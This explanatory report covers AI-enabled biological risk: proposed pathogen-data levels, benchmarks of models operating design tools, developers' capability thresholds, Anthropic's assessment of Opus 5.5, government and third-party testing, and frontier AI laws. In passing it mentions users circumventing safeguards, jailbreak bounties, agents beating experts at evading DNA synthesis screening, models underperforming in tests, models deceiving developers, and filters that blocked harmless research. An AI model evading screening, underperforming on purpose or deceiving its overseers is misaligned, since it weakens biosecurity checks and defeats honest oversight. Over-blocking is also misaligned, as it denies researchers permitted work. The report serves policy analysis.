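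According to a summary by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024), a national security memorandum of October 2024 told the National Science Foundation to bring universities and scientific publishers together within 180 days to develop voluntary standards for publishing biological models and datasets that could contribute to harm. It also told White House offices to produce guidance on the benefits and risks of in silico research within 540 days, or by about April 2026. The July 2026 policy doesn't refer to any such guidance.

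The only compulsory measure was a reporting duty based on computing power. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), set the general threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations used in training, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute*. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10<sup>23</sup>, a thousand times lower. Developers above the threshold would have had to report to the government, but the order did not ban them from training or releasing a model on that basis. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and no federal rule has restored the biological threshold.

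Losing the threshold matters less than it might seem, because the size of a training run is at best a rough guide to danger. Computing power is easy to count, and a low threshold would have helped officials identify the largest biological models. But a small model trained on carefully chosen pathogen data could stay below 10<sup>23</sup> operations, and so could a team that gave an existing model a little extra training. The word "primarily" also raised doubts about whether the threshold covered a model that combined biological sequences with a larger amount of ordinary text.

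### A proposal to control new pathogen data

Another approach is to control the data that goes into the models. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), each with its own restrictions. Their names resemble those of laboratory biosafety levels, but the two systems are otherwise unrelated. The BDLs would apply only to newly created data, since nobody can recall data that is already public. At a 2025 meeting for the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar conference on the risks of early genetic engineering, more than 100 researchers endorsed the general idea of controlling data.

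| Level | What an AI model could learn from the data | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers most biological data | None, though monitoring is optional |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants, fungi and other complex organisms | Managed access, with a record of use |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics move between species, survive outside a host or avoid detection | Confirmed identity of the user |
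| BDL-3 | How viruses likely to infect people spread, cause disease, or resist immunity and treatment | Approval of the particular use, in a secure system |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than the natural forms | Screening in advance, in a secure system with further checks |

At the top two levels, scientists would work in a "trusted research environment", a closed computer system where they could run their code on the data and take away only results that had passed a check. For the most hazardous data, the system should also stop them from removing a trained model. Health researchers already study patient records this way, for example through OpenSAFELY in England, but such systems have not had to support very large AI training runs. Under the proposal, Congress would pay for a shared platform because small laboratories could not afford their own.

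Congress would also create a Pathogen Data Board of experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics to write the rules. A project's lead scientist would classify the data before collecting it, ideally with a simple tool from the Board. An institutional or regional committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and the Board would handle the most worrying types of experiment itself. Scientists could appeal to an independent body. The rules would apply to everyone, including companies that take no government money. The Board would lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a serious outbreak.

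Bloomfield and colleagues want these rules to be objective because earlier research policies asked people without the relevant expertise to decide, for instance, whether an experiment was "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious. Clear definitions would mean that similar datasets are treated alike and that scientists avoid long arguments about which rules apply. They also want a neutral body to enforce the rules. In their view, NIH is too close to research it funds, and its committees on access to human genetic data have sometimes taken months to make decisions that applicants found arbitrary.

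The July 2026 policy relied more on judgement, with its test of harm to society and a review panel set up by the funding agencies. However, the data proposal is not yet as objective as it is meant to be. Its definitions of the levels cover data "reasonably anticipated" to teach an AI system about some property of a virus, although it criticises the research policies for using the same phrase. It also leaves the Board to specify the virus families, types of data and quantities. Even so, a clear rule should be easier to write for data than for experiments, because an official can check what a dataset contains and how large it is but has to predict the effects of an experiment.

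No US body has adopted the levels, and the bills on biological data in this Congress have different aims. One Senate bill, S. 4069, would direct NIST to help make biological datasets ready for AI models, according to the Congressional Research Service. Another pair of bills would protect genetic data systems from attackers, according to the National Law Review article *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing as Critical Infrastructure*, which doesn't mention ranking pathogen data by risk. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that NIH issue a first version of the levels if Congress doesn't act. Like other funding conditions, that version wouldn't cover privately funded research.

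### How well exclusion and managed access hold

Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that some developers have already voluntarily left out virology data because they worried about releasing the capability it might give a model. Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, explains in the report that the concern is about models trained on DNA and other biological data, not ordinary versions of ChatGPT or Claude.

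The exclusions seem to have worked in the models as released, judging by results that Bloomfield and colleagues cite for two of them. ESM3, which generates proteins, did noticeably worse on virus-related tests after its developers removed viral proteins from its training data. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect complex organisms, and the model was poor at predicting how mutations affect viruses that infect people. These results come mostly from prediction tests on a computer, so they do not show how much harder the exclusions make it to produce a working pathogen.

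Excluding data from training is a weaker safeguard when a model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters and change them. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* notes that Evo 2's developers released the code and technical information openly, which makes it harder to control how people use the model. Several of the researchers behind the data proposal tested this by training Evo 2 further on viruses that infect people. The altered model became better at predicting sequences it had not seen from such viruses, and at identifying variants of the COVID-19 virus that could escape immunity. Someone with the missing data and the skill to use it can therefore partly reverse the exclusion. The finding comes from a working paper, and better prediction still falls short of a working design.

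This is also the best argument for controlling new data as well as models. Leaving dangerous data out of an open model makes its release less risky if the data is hard to obtain elsewhere, but mostly adds inconvenience if anyone can download it. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore expect data controls to make open-source models easier to defend. The benefit would be greatest for detailed laboratory measurements, which are expensive to produce, and much smaller for ordinary viral sequences, since large collections are already public.

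The proposal also assumes that a model needs a particular kind of data to learn a related skill. It acknowledges that this may be wrong, because several existing models predict from sequences alone how well a virus will function. If future models can learn the dangerous properties from large amounts of ordinary sequence data, the levels will need revision, and controls on the most sensitive laboratory results may achieve much less than intended.

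Under managed access, a developer or data holder decides who may use a model or dataset, rather than letting people download a copy. The provider can check identities, limit how much each person uses and withdraw permission. But there is little evidence that this stops misuse. The Congressional Research Service describes a September 2026 report from Anthropic about people who had circumvented the company's biological safeguards and its restrictions on access from certain regions. They were working scientists, and Anthropic did not claim that they meant harm. The case concerns a general-purpose model, but it suggests that a company can restrict access and still serve people it intended to exclude.

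Some of the stronger methods in the data proposal are also not ready to use. Hidden marks that would let officials trace leaked data may not survive editing or laboratory work. The proposal acknowledges that keeping sensitive data masked throughout a research project is an unsolved problem and may be impossible. Managed access currently works best when the data or model stays on the provider's computers, and it cannot restrict the many biological tools that people have already downloaded.

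### Language models that operate design tools

Until recently, even openly available design tools required some expertise to use. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could supply that expertise. In this benchmark from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, a model uses specialised software to design a protein from a virus that infects people. The paper withholds the virus's name and the properties involved.

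In ABLE, one task is to plan the work and the other eight are to carry it out. Fifteen models attempted each task ten times and received a score from 0 to 1. Eleven human specialists also did three of the tasks without AI help.

Seven of the models, all from Anthropic or OpenAI, refused every task. Among the rest, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Pro did best overall. Both averaged 0.88 for planning, compared with 0.55 for the specialists. For interpreting results, they averaged 0.90 and 0.92, compared with the specialists' 0.70. The specialists scored 0.86 on hands-on use of a design tool, the same as Claude Sonnet 4 and higher than Gemini 3 Pro's 0.76. The four open-weight models were generally weaker, particularly on long tasks with heavy tool use.

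A model can score well on individual tasks and still be unreliable at completing the whole design sequence. Gemini 3 Pro was the only model to get a perfect score at least once on all eight practical tasks. Cai and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's success rates on the tasks to estimate its chance of completing the whole sequence. This gives about 3% for Gemini 3 Pro and zero for Claude Sonnet 4, which never got a perfect score on one of the tasks. These estimates are rough, because they are based on only ten attempts per task, and they count only perfect scores. They also favor the models in one respect, because the researchers supplied correct answers from earlier steps where a task needed them.

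The newest models in the test date from late 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do. Nobody made the proteins. ABLE shows that language models had become useful assistants for this kind of software, and in some tasks better than specialists working under a time limit, but it doesn't show that a novice could produce a dangerous virus. Under the computer-only clause, a federally funded US team could carry out every step without breaking the July 2026 policy, provided that it had no plan to make the result and no entity of concern took part.

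### Whether research review should cover this work

According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, the scientists Alexander Norman and Dalan Bailey argue in *Nature* that policies on dual-use research should reflect the risks from new technology, including AI, while recognising the benefits of genetically modifying viruses. The main reason to review computational work itself is that other people can copy a design or model as soon as it is published, so a review that starts when its creator orders DNA comes too late to stop them.

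The usual reply is that AI designs may not work. The Congressional Research Service points out that nobody knows whether a design is useful or dangerous until somebody makes and tests it. That reply is weaker now that some designs have worked. Scientific American's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?* describes real viruses that researchers made from AI designs. These viruses infect bacteria and are more than 90% similar to certain known viruses, so they are far from proof that AI can invent a human pathogen. Chan and colleagues had found no published case of that as of September 2026. This uncertainty is a good reason not to review every design file, but a weaker reason to ignore models and datasets, since a person with a good model can try again after a design fails.

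The more serious objection is the burden on ordinary research. Biologists routinely use computational tools, and the same model may help one team update a vaccine and another make a virus more dangerous. The July 2026 policy requires institutional committees to have members who know life science, but not members who understand AI. If these committees had to predict every possible use of a model, they would either approve almost everything or delay much harmless work. The data proposal could also affect a lot of ordinary biology. It aims to leave most biological data unrestricted, but its first restricted level includes new genetic sequences from any virus that infects complex organisms. Read literally, that would include sequences from a laboratory tracking a viral disease of potatoes.

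The case for checking designs when somebody orders the DNA is that a supplier can do this whether the design came from a university, a company or a model downloaded abroad. If the government could have only one checkpoint, this would probably be the best place for it. But the title of the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* suggests that the November 2026 policy doesn't reach customers outside the federal funding system. NIST's warning about AI-designed sequences also implies that a supplier could check an order properly and still miss the danger.

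These weaknesses justify some earlier checks, but only for a small part of computational biology. The best candidates are new datasets that link changes in human viruses to how those viruses spread or cause disease, and models trained on such data. A funder could require a review before a grant holder releases either one, without reviewing every protein design. The funder would have to define the data precisely, and could make an exception during outbreaks, as the data proposal does.

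## Testing a general-purpose model for biological risk before release

Before releasing a general-purpose model, its developer tests how much the model could help the few users who might want a biological weapon. The developer does this because, unlike a committee that reviews a laboratory project, it has no written plan to read and has to consider everything users might ask.

The Congressional Research Service reported in November 2026 that Congress had passed no law giving an agency broad authority to regulate AI. American developers set most of their own rules for testing models for biological risk, although California and the European Union now impose some duties on these companies.

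The large developers follow roughly the same procedure. They describe a threat, such as a person with some scientific training who wants to make a known pathogen. They set a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which they promise to add safeguards or hold back the model. Then they test the model, decide whether it has reached the threshold, and add safeguards if it has.

Most of the tests are meant to estimate uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with other available resources, such as an internet search. A model that repeats a textbook gives almost no uplift to someone who can borrow the book, but one that works out why an experiment failed might give a lot.

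### The companies' thresholds

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 sets out the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. (A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model.) One threshold, CB-1, concerns known weapons. A model reaches it if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree, to obtain and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.

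A model reaches CB-2, which concerns new weapons, if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing them. Anthropic gives the example of a well-funded team that would normally have to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists. The model would have CB-2 capabilities if the team could use it instead of a specialist, from design through deployment.

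OpenAI calls its two levels High and Critical, and Google DeepMind has used a single level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The table paraphrases all three companies' thresholds and gives the date of each version, because companies revise these documents often.

| Company and version | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2026 | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain known weapons and use them | CB-2: replaces the rare experts needed to develop new weapons |
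| OpenAI, April 2025 | High: gives people with basic relevant training meaningful help to create known threats | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a threat without human involvement |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | CBRN uplift 1: helps people with low or medium resources enough to add to the expected harm on a severe scale | None |

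Anthropic's and OpenAI's lower thresholds are similar. Their upper thresholds differ more, because OpenAI's can also apply to a system that works alone with laboratory equipment, whether or not it could replace a leading scientist. Google DeepMind's definition is based on expected harm, so its assessors have to consider how likely an attack is as well as what the model can do.

OpenAI's text also compares the model with the tools people had in 2021. The year matters because if a company compares each new model with whatever is already available, including last year's models, every release may look like a small step even when the total change is large.

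None of the definitions specifies how much help is "significant" or "meaningful", and the companies can rewrite them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section on an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Two models that "did not cross CB-2" may therefore have been held to different thresholds, if their developer assessed one before the change and the other after it.

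The most capable models at both Anthropic and OpenAI now fall between the two thresholds. OpenAI found that GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a version of GPT-5.5 with extra training in biology, met the High threshold but not the Critical one. Anthropic has reached the equivalent conclusion about its recent models. So the question now is whether a model is approaching the upper threshold, which is harder to test for than the lower one.

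### What each kind of test can show

Asking a model knowledge questions is the cheapest way to test it. The best-known set of questions in this field is the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems and includes images. Chan and colleagues report that the leading model in the original study answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, while virologists correctly answered 22.1% of those in their own specialities. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58% in September 2026.

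These scores are evidence that models know things scientists usually learn by experience, but poor evidence that a person could act on the answers. Small differences between models mean little. When Anthropic updated its software for running the test, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 56% to 59%, which reversed their order.

In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model and then judge what they received. Anthropic's experts score uplift from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights that few people in the world could provide). They also score how feasible the resulting plan is, from 0 to 3. An expert can follow a long conversation and notice a subtle mistake that would not come up in a set of short questions.

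Few people are qualified to do this testing, and they disagree. Two of the chemistry experts who tested Mythos 5.1 considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Experts also know which questions to ask and which answers to distrust, so novices may not get the same results.

In agent tasks, the model must use software tools to complete a job with many steps. These tests come closest to how scientists now use these systems. In ABC-Bench, a set of such tasks described by Chan and colleagues, every AI agent beat the median human expert at designing DNA fragments, evading synthesis screening and programming laboratory robots. When the researchers ran some of the robot instructions in a laboratory, the robot assembled DNA with the expected sequence.

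An agent's score depends partly on its tools and the computing time testers allow. A low score may only mean that the testers set the model up badly, so it is weaker evidence of safety than a high score is of danger. The scoring can also be wrong. Anthropic plans to drop a test of whether models can design DNA that gets past suppliers' checks, because the automatic grader may accept designs that wouldn't work biologically and reject some that would.

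A controlled trial measures uplift directly. Researchers randomly assign people to two groups, give one a language model and the other only the internet, and compare what they achieve. According to Chan and colleagues, an OpenAI study of 100 people found that GPT-4 gave at most a mild improvement on questions about creating biological threats, and the difference was not statistically significant. RAND compared attack plans that people wrote with and without a language model, and found no significant difference in how viable the plans were.

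Those studies used early models. In a 2026 study of eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, novices with a language model were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Chan and colleagues warn against comparing such figures directly, because some studies measure written answers and others measure laboratory work. They want future tests to include separate results for finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure.

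If a model refuses to answer in any of these tests, the testers learn about its safeguards but nothing about its underlying ability. Developers therefore often test a "helpful-only" version, which has had little or no training to refuse. But the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks.

Developers then test the safeguards separately. According to the Congressional Research Service, OpenAI, for example, has offered up to $50,000 to people who find a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats ChatGPT's biological safeguards across many questions.

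### The laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best direct evidence about physical laboratory work comes from a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. They gave 153 novices laboratory tasks that model parts of producing a virus. Some participants could use mid-2025 language models and the internet, while the others could use only the internet.

Only 5.2% of the group with language models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group with only the internet. If the groups were about the same size, that is roughly four people compared with five. One more success in the language-model group would have removed most of the difference, so the result doesn't show that the models made people worse at the work.

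The researchers also estimated that people with a language model were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with the models reducing the success rate by a quarter or more than doubling it. The researchers did this analysis after seeing the results, which is another reason for caution. Chan and colleagues add that participants with language models got modestly further through the tasks.

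SecureBio and RAND later analysed the transcripts of the participants' conversations with the models. Completion rates alone don't show whether novices failed because the model gave bad advice or because they didn't ask for good advice or couldn't carry it out. This matters for predicting how much newer models will help novices, because a better model can correct bad advice but can do much less about an unsteady hand or a contaminated sample.

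No published trial of this kind appears to have used a model released in 2026. This gap is serious because models have become much better at related work on computers. It is hard to close because recruiting and supervising novices in a laboratory takes months, while developers release new models every few weeks.

Some researchers think the trial's result would be misleading even if it were up to date. Chan and colleagues describe an analysis arguing that people overstate the importance of tacit knowledge, the practical skill scientists learn by doing. The analysis found that leading models could accurately guide a user through producing a known virus. But accurate guidance is only part of what a novice needs, and it would take another trial to find out how large a part.

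The trial is a good reason to doubt that the chatbots of mid-2025 could turn novices into competent virologists, but a weak reason for confidence about current models. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold includes people with some training, and the trial provides little evidence about them. They may benefit more than novices because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers.

### Claude Opus 5.5, from threshold to decision

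Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. The model's *System Card* (2026) treats it as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, based largely on a comparison with Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from that model across the biological and chemical tests, and it didn't improve on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

The decision on Opus 5.5 therefore relies heavily on the assessment of Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic published three weeks earlier. Comparing a new model with a similar one is quicker than assessing it from scratch, but any mistake in the first assessment carries over to the second. The scores below are for Mythos 5.1.

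For CB-1, Anthropic used three automated tests:

- On two long virology tasks, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87 out of 1. Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable.
- On the Virology Capabilities Test, its 58% was far above the experts' average.
- On the test of evading DNA suppliers' checks, it met all five criteria for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic's lowest level of concern requires all ten.

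Anthropic concluded that the model "may cross" the CB-1 threshold. It acknowledges that nobody can say with full confidence that the model does, and it applies the safeguards as if it had. This is sensible because the company doesn't have to prove that a model is dangerous before restricting it.

The evidence on CB-2 is more mixed. Biologists gave the model a median uplift score of 2 out of 4, which means it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. No expert has yet rated any of the company's models as equal to a world-leading specialist. Reviewers found quantities that were wrong by about a factor of ten, figures that turned out to be guesses, and plans that were too optimistic until somebody challenged them. The model also rarely produced new ideas and tended to return to the same design whatever people asked.

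For the first time, Anthropic also asked scientists in its fellowship programme to try to design a new or enhanced agent with the model's help. The model contributed a good deal to the designs, but assessors rated the plans only marginally feasible, and the fellows had to draw on their own knowledge to get useful answers from it.

One exercise suggests the opposite. Frontier Design Group, an outside firm, paired five biologists with experts in language models and gave the teams 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been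 impossible without the model.

Both Frontier Design and Anthropic interpret this as showing that generalists with the model largely overcame their lack of expertise. That is close to the definition of CB-2, which is about replacing scarce experts. The exercise doesn't settle whether the model meets that definition, because the teams planned a defence on paper, nobody tested the plans in a laboratory, and the specialists noticed a technical trade-off that the model had missed. Still, concluding that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2 means giving more weight to the experts' complaints than to this result. Anthropic says it holds that conclusion "with some uncertainty".

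Anthropic put Opus 5.5 in the same category and released it with the expanded biological safeguards it had used for Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The company's protections for Mythos 5.1 include classifiers (AI filters that check conversations as they happen), rewards for people who report weaknesses, a rapid response to jailbreaks, and security against theft of the model. The expanded safeguards also restrict legitimate research that could have dangerous uses.

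The threshold decision alone doesn't determine how strict the safeguards are. In July 2026, Anthropic also treated Claude Opus 5 as above CB-1 and below CB-2, but judged that it posed no more chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5 and released it with the same protections as the older Claude Opus 4.8. As a result, either Opus 5 or Mythos 5 may block scientific work that the other allows, even though both have the same classification.

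A company can also change its safeguards after release. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August because the filters were stopping too much harmless work. Anthropic continued to bar dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

Organisations whose research is restricted by the safeguards on Opus 5.5 can apply to Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). Through the same programme, vetted users can get Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser restrictions. A vaccine laboratory may therefore need approval from Anthropic as well as from its own safety committee.

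### CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute

Two government bodies also test models. CAISI is part of NIST, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the British government's science and technology department. Both examine whether models could help with biological weapons, chemical weapons or cyberattacks, and how well the models' safeguards work.

The US and British AI institutes depend on voluntary agreements for early access to models. In August 2024 the US institute, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Later that year, it and the British institute tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, including their biological abilities, before release. The institutes published their findings within about a month after each model came out, so the public could not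 use them to judge whether the release should go ahead.

Those joint reports were unusually detailed. For many later models, the public has had to rely on a short passage about the government's tests in the developer's own system card. UK AISI also publishes combined results that describe trends without identifying each model. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a full account of which model helped with which step of making a weapon could help an attacker. But it means outsiders often can't tell whether a government tester agreed with the company's decision.

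Neither body can stop a release, because CAISI has no licensing power over AI models and UK AISI is not a regulator. They can tell the developer what they found, advise ministers or officials, and publish a warning. A company that ignored the warning would risk its reputation and perhaps its relations with the government, but the testers could not impose a penalty.

Government testers' main advantage over private testers is their access to classified knowledge about weapons, which lets them check a model's answers against information that no company should have. Their main weakness is that a developer can end the arrangement, so they take a risk if they demand a lot.

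### Who should do the grading

Critics complain that developers assess their own models. The company chooses the threat, sets the threshold, selects the tests and interprets the results, all while preparing to sell the product. If the results are close to the threshold, the people deciding know that a stricter reading could cost their employer a great deal of money.

Developers can reply that only they have the necessary access and expertise. They have the unreleased model, the versions without safeguards and the records of how it behaved during training. Sharing these with outsiders could lead to leaks or theft, and the biological details of the tests may be too dangerous to publish.

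The argument about access is much stronger than the argument about expertise. Anthropic plainly needs outside expertise already. SecureBio and other outside organisations helped build its virology tests, and Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, worked with it on two tests for CB-2. External specialists did some of the red-teaming, and Frontier Design ran the crop exercise. Anthropic could also choose to give outsiders more access, with security checks and limits on what they publish.

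The company has published results that don't suit it, such as the success of the generalist teams. Self-assessment is better than no assessment, and a detailed system card lets readers challenge its conclusion, but only using the information the company chooses to publish.

Outside testing is currently limited. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) lists Frontier Design and METR among the external evaluators that tested the model before release. METR (2026), an independent organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, reports that it had access to the model for ten business days and received no payment. METR drafted its summary, Anthropic could then review and edit the text, and METR approved the final version.

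METR examined whether Opus 5.5 was speeding up AI research, so its work has no bearing on biological risk. METR also states that it was not trying to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its policies. The phrase "tested by external evaluators" in an announcement therefore doesn't show which risk they tested, or whether they judged the company's conclusion or only contributed evidence to it.

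Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to go further and embed third-party evaluators in their companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that AI companies do this in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September 2026. Anthropic committed to doing so without waiting for its competitors, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged that his company would match the commitment.

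An evaluator who works inside a company could see much more than one who receives a nearly finished model for two weeks. They could see early test results and which tests the company dropped, and ask the red-teamers what they really thought. They could also examine internal use, which matters because a company's own staff may use a powerful model for months before the public does. Opus 5.5 came out ten days after the essay, so METR's short period of access is not a fair test of the promise.

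Embedded evaluators are at risk of adopting the company's outlook, especially if the company pays them and can end their contract. A good arrangement would give them all the evidence behind the company's decision on biological risk, including what is too sensitive to publish, and enough time to question it before the model is released. Some of the evaluators would need to be biologists, because expertise in AI research is not enough to judge a plan for making a pathogen.

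The most useful protection for evaluators would be the right to publish a short conclusion that the company can check for dangerous details but can't otherwise edit. They still couldn't stop a release, but the company would have to explain publicly why it had gone ahead against their advice. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic proposed a system in June 2026 in which developers would test their models, publish the findings and answer to a government agency. The agency could block a release only if a law gave it that power.

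## Laws that oblige AI developers to assess biological risk

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires the largest AI developers to assess whether their models could contribute to a catastrophe, including an attack with a biological weapon. These laws mostly mandate what the leading companies were already doing, and developers still choose most of the tests. Only the EU's law allows an authority to take a model off the market.

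California became the first US state to act when Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. He had vetoed a stricter bill the year before, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to California's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The amendments cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and the maximum for later violations from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

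Illinois followed with SB 315, which the state senate passed by 52 votes to 5 and the house by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026.

The EU's 2024 AI Act regulates many uses of AI. Its relevant duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most advanced models. The table also includes two California laws from September 2026 that regulate the people who audit AI.

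| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk on the EU market, which the Act presumes above 10<sup>25</sup> training operations | Evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026; models already on sale in August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 |
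| California SB 53 | Developers of general models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations; most duties need annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it; summarise risk assessments at each release; report incidents within 15 days | Attorney General; reports go to the Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation | Since 1 January 2026 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | AI auditors | Meet state criteria to become a recognised verifier (SB 813); standards for auditors on a state registry (AB 1405) | Government Operations Agency (SB 813) | Loss of recognition (SB 813) | SB 813 criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
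| New York RAISE Act | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As in California, but incidents within 72 hours; also a disclosure statement every two years | Attorney General; an office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California, but incidents within 72 hours; also a yearly disclosure statement and a yearly independent audit | Attorney General; Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation; $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement | From 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |

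The disclosure statements in New York and Illinois create a register of developers. They cover a company's owners, addresses and contacts, but not how dangerous its models are.

Under the state laws, a start-up that trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations but earns less than $500 million still has to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about the model, such as its release date and intended uses. But the main penalty clauses in all three laws apply only to "large" developers, and the start-up's revenue is too low to qualify, so the state could not use those clauses to fine it for failing to report or publish.

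### Which harms count

The three state laws define "catastrophic risk" in almost the same words. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the text of SB 53, which defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys or damages more than $1 billion of property. The model must also have done one of a few listed things. The one relevant to biology is giving someone "expert-level assistance" to make or release a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon.

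An engineered disease of crops or livestock could qualify under the property test, because crops and animals are property. It is less clear whether lost trade would count, for example if other countries stopped buying a country's beef. The July 2026 research policy expressly includes that kind of loss.

The laws exclude information that anyone could find in a substantially similar form somewhere other than a foundation model (their term for a general-purpose model). This is close to the idea of uplift. Since other foundation models don't count as sources, a developer can't argue that its model is harmless because a rival's chatbot already gives the same answers. The exclusion is harder to apply when a model combines facts from fifty published papers into one workable plan that may not exist anywhere else. On the more natural reading, the exclusion wouldn't cover that plan.

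A separate definition determines which incidents a developer must report, and for biology it is narrow. Suppose a user defeats a model's safeguards and gets serious help with a pathogen, but the police arrest him before he makes anything. The developer would probably have no duty to report this, because the laws cover harm that results from a catastrophic risk, and nobody has been harmed. They do cover a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises the risk, even if no one is hurt. California's legislature deliberately narrowed the definition, and an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists, among the changes to the bill, limiting some kinds of incident to those that cause harm. As a result, the state may not hear about the near misses that would be most useful for preventing an attack.

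The EU's definition of systemic risk sets no minimum number of deaths. Under Article 3 of the AI Act, a systemic risk is one that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, can spread at scale, and has a significant impact on the EU market through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to areas such as public health and security. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the Commission published in July 2025, makes this vague definition more specific by listing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk as one of four risks that every signatory must assess for each model with systemic risk.

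The code's description of that risk includes accidents as well as attacks. It covers models that make it much easier for malicious people to obtain or use such weapons, and models that greatly increase the damage they could do. These are also the two concerns behind the companies' own thresholds.

### What "assess" means in each law

The state laws require a large AI developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes its approach to ten topics, including how it sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, reduces the risks it finds, and uses outside assessors. The developer chooses the thresholds, and no state requires it to meet an outside standard for biological risk, such as a particular test or score.

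In California, a large developer that ignores its own safety framework now risks a penalty of up to $1 million as well as damage to its reputation. However, the more detailed a company's framework is, the more commitments it could break, so the law could encourage developers to write vague ones. New York's version partly guards against this. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, and the Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes.

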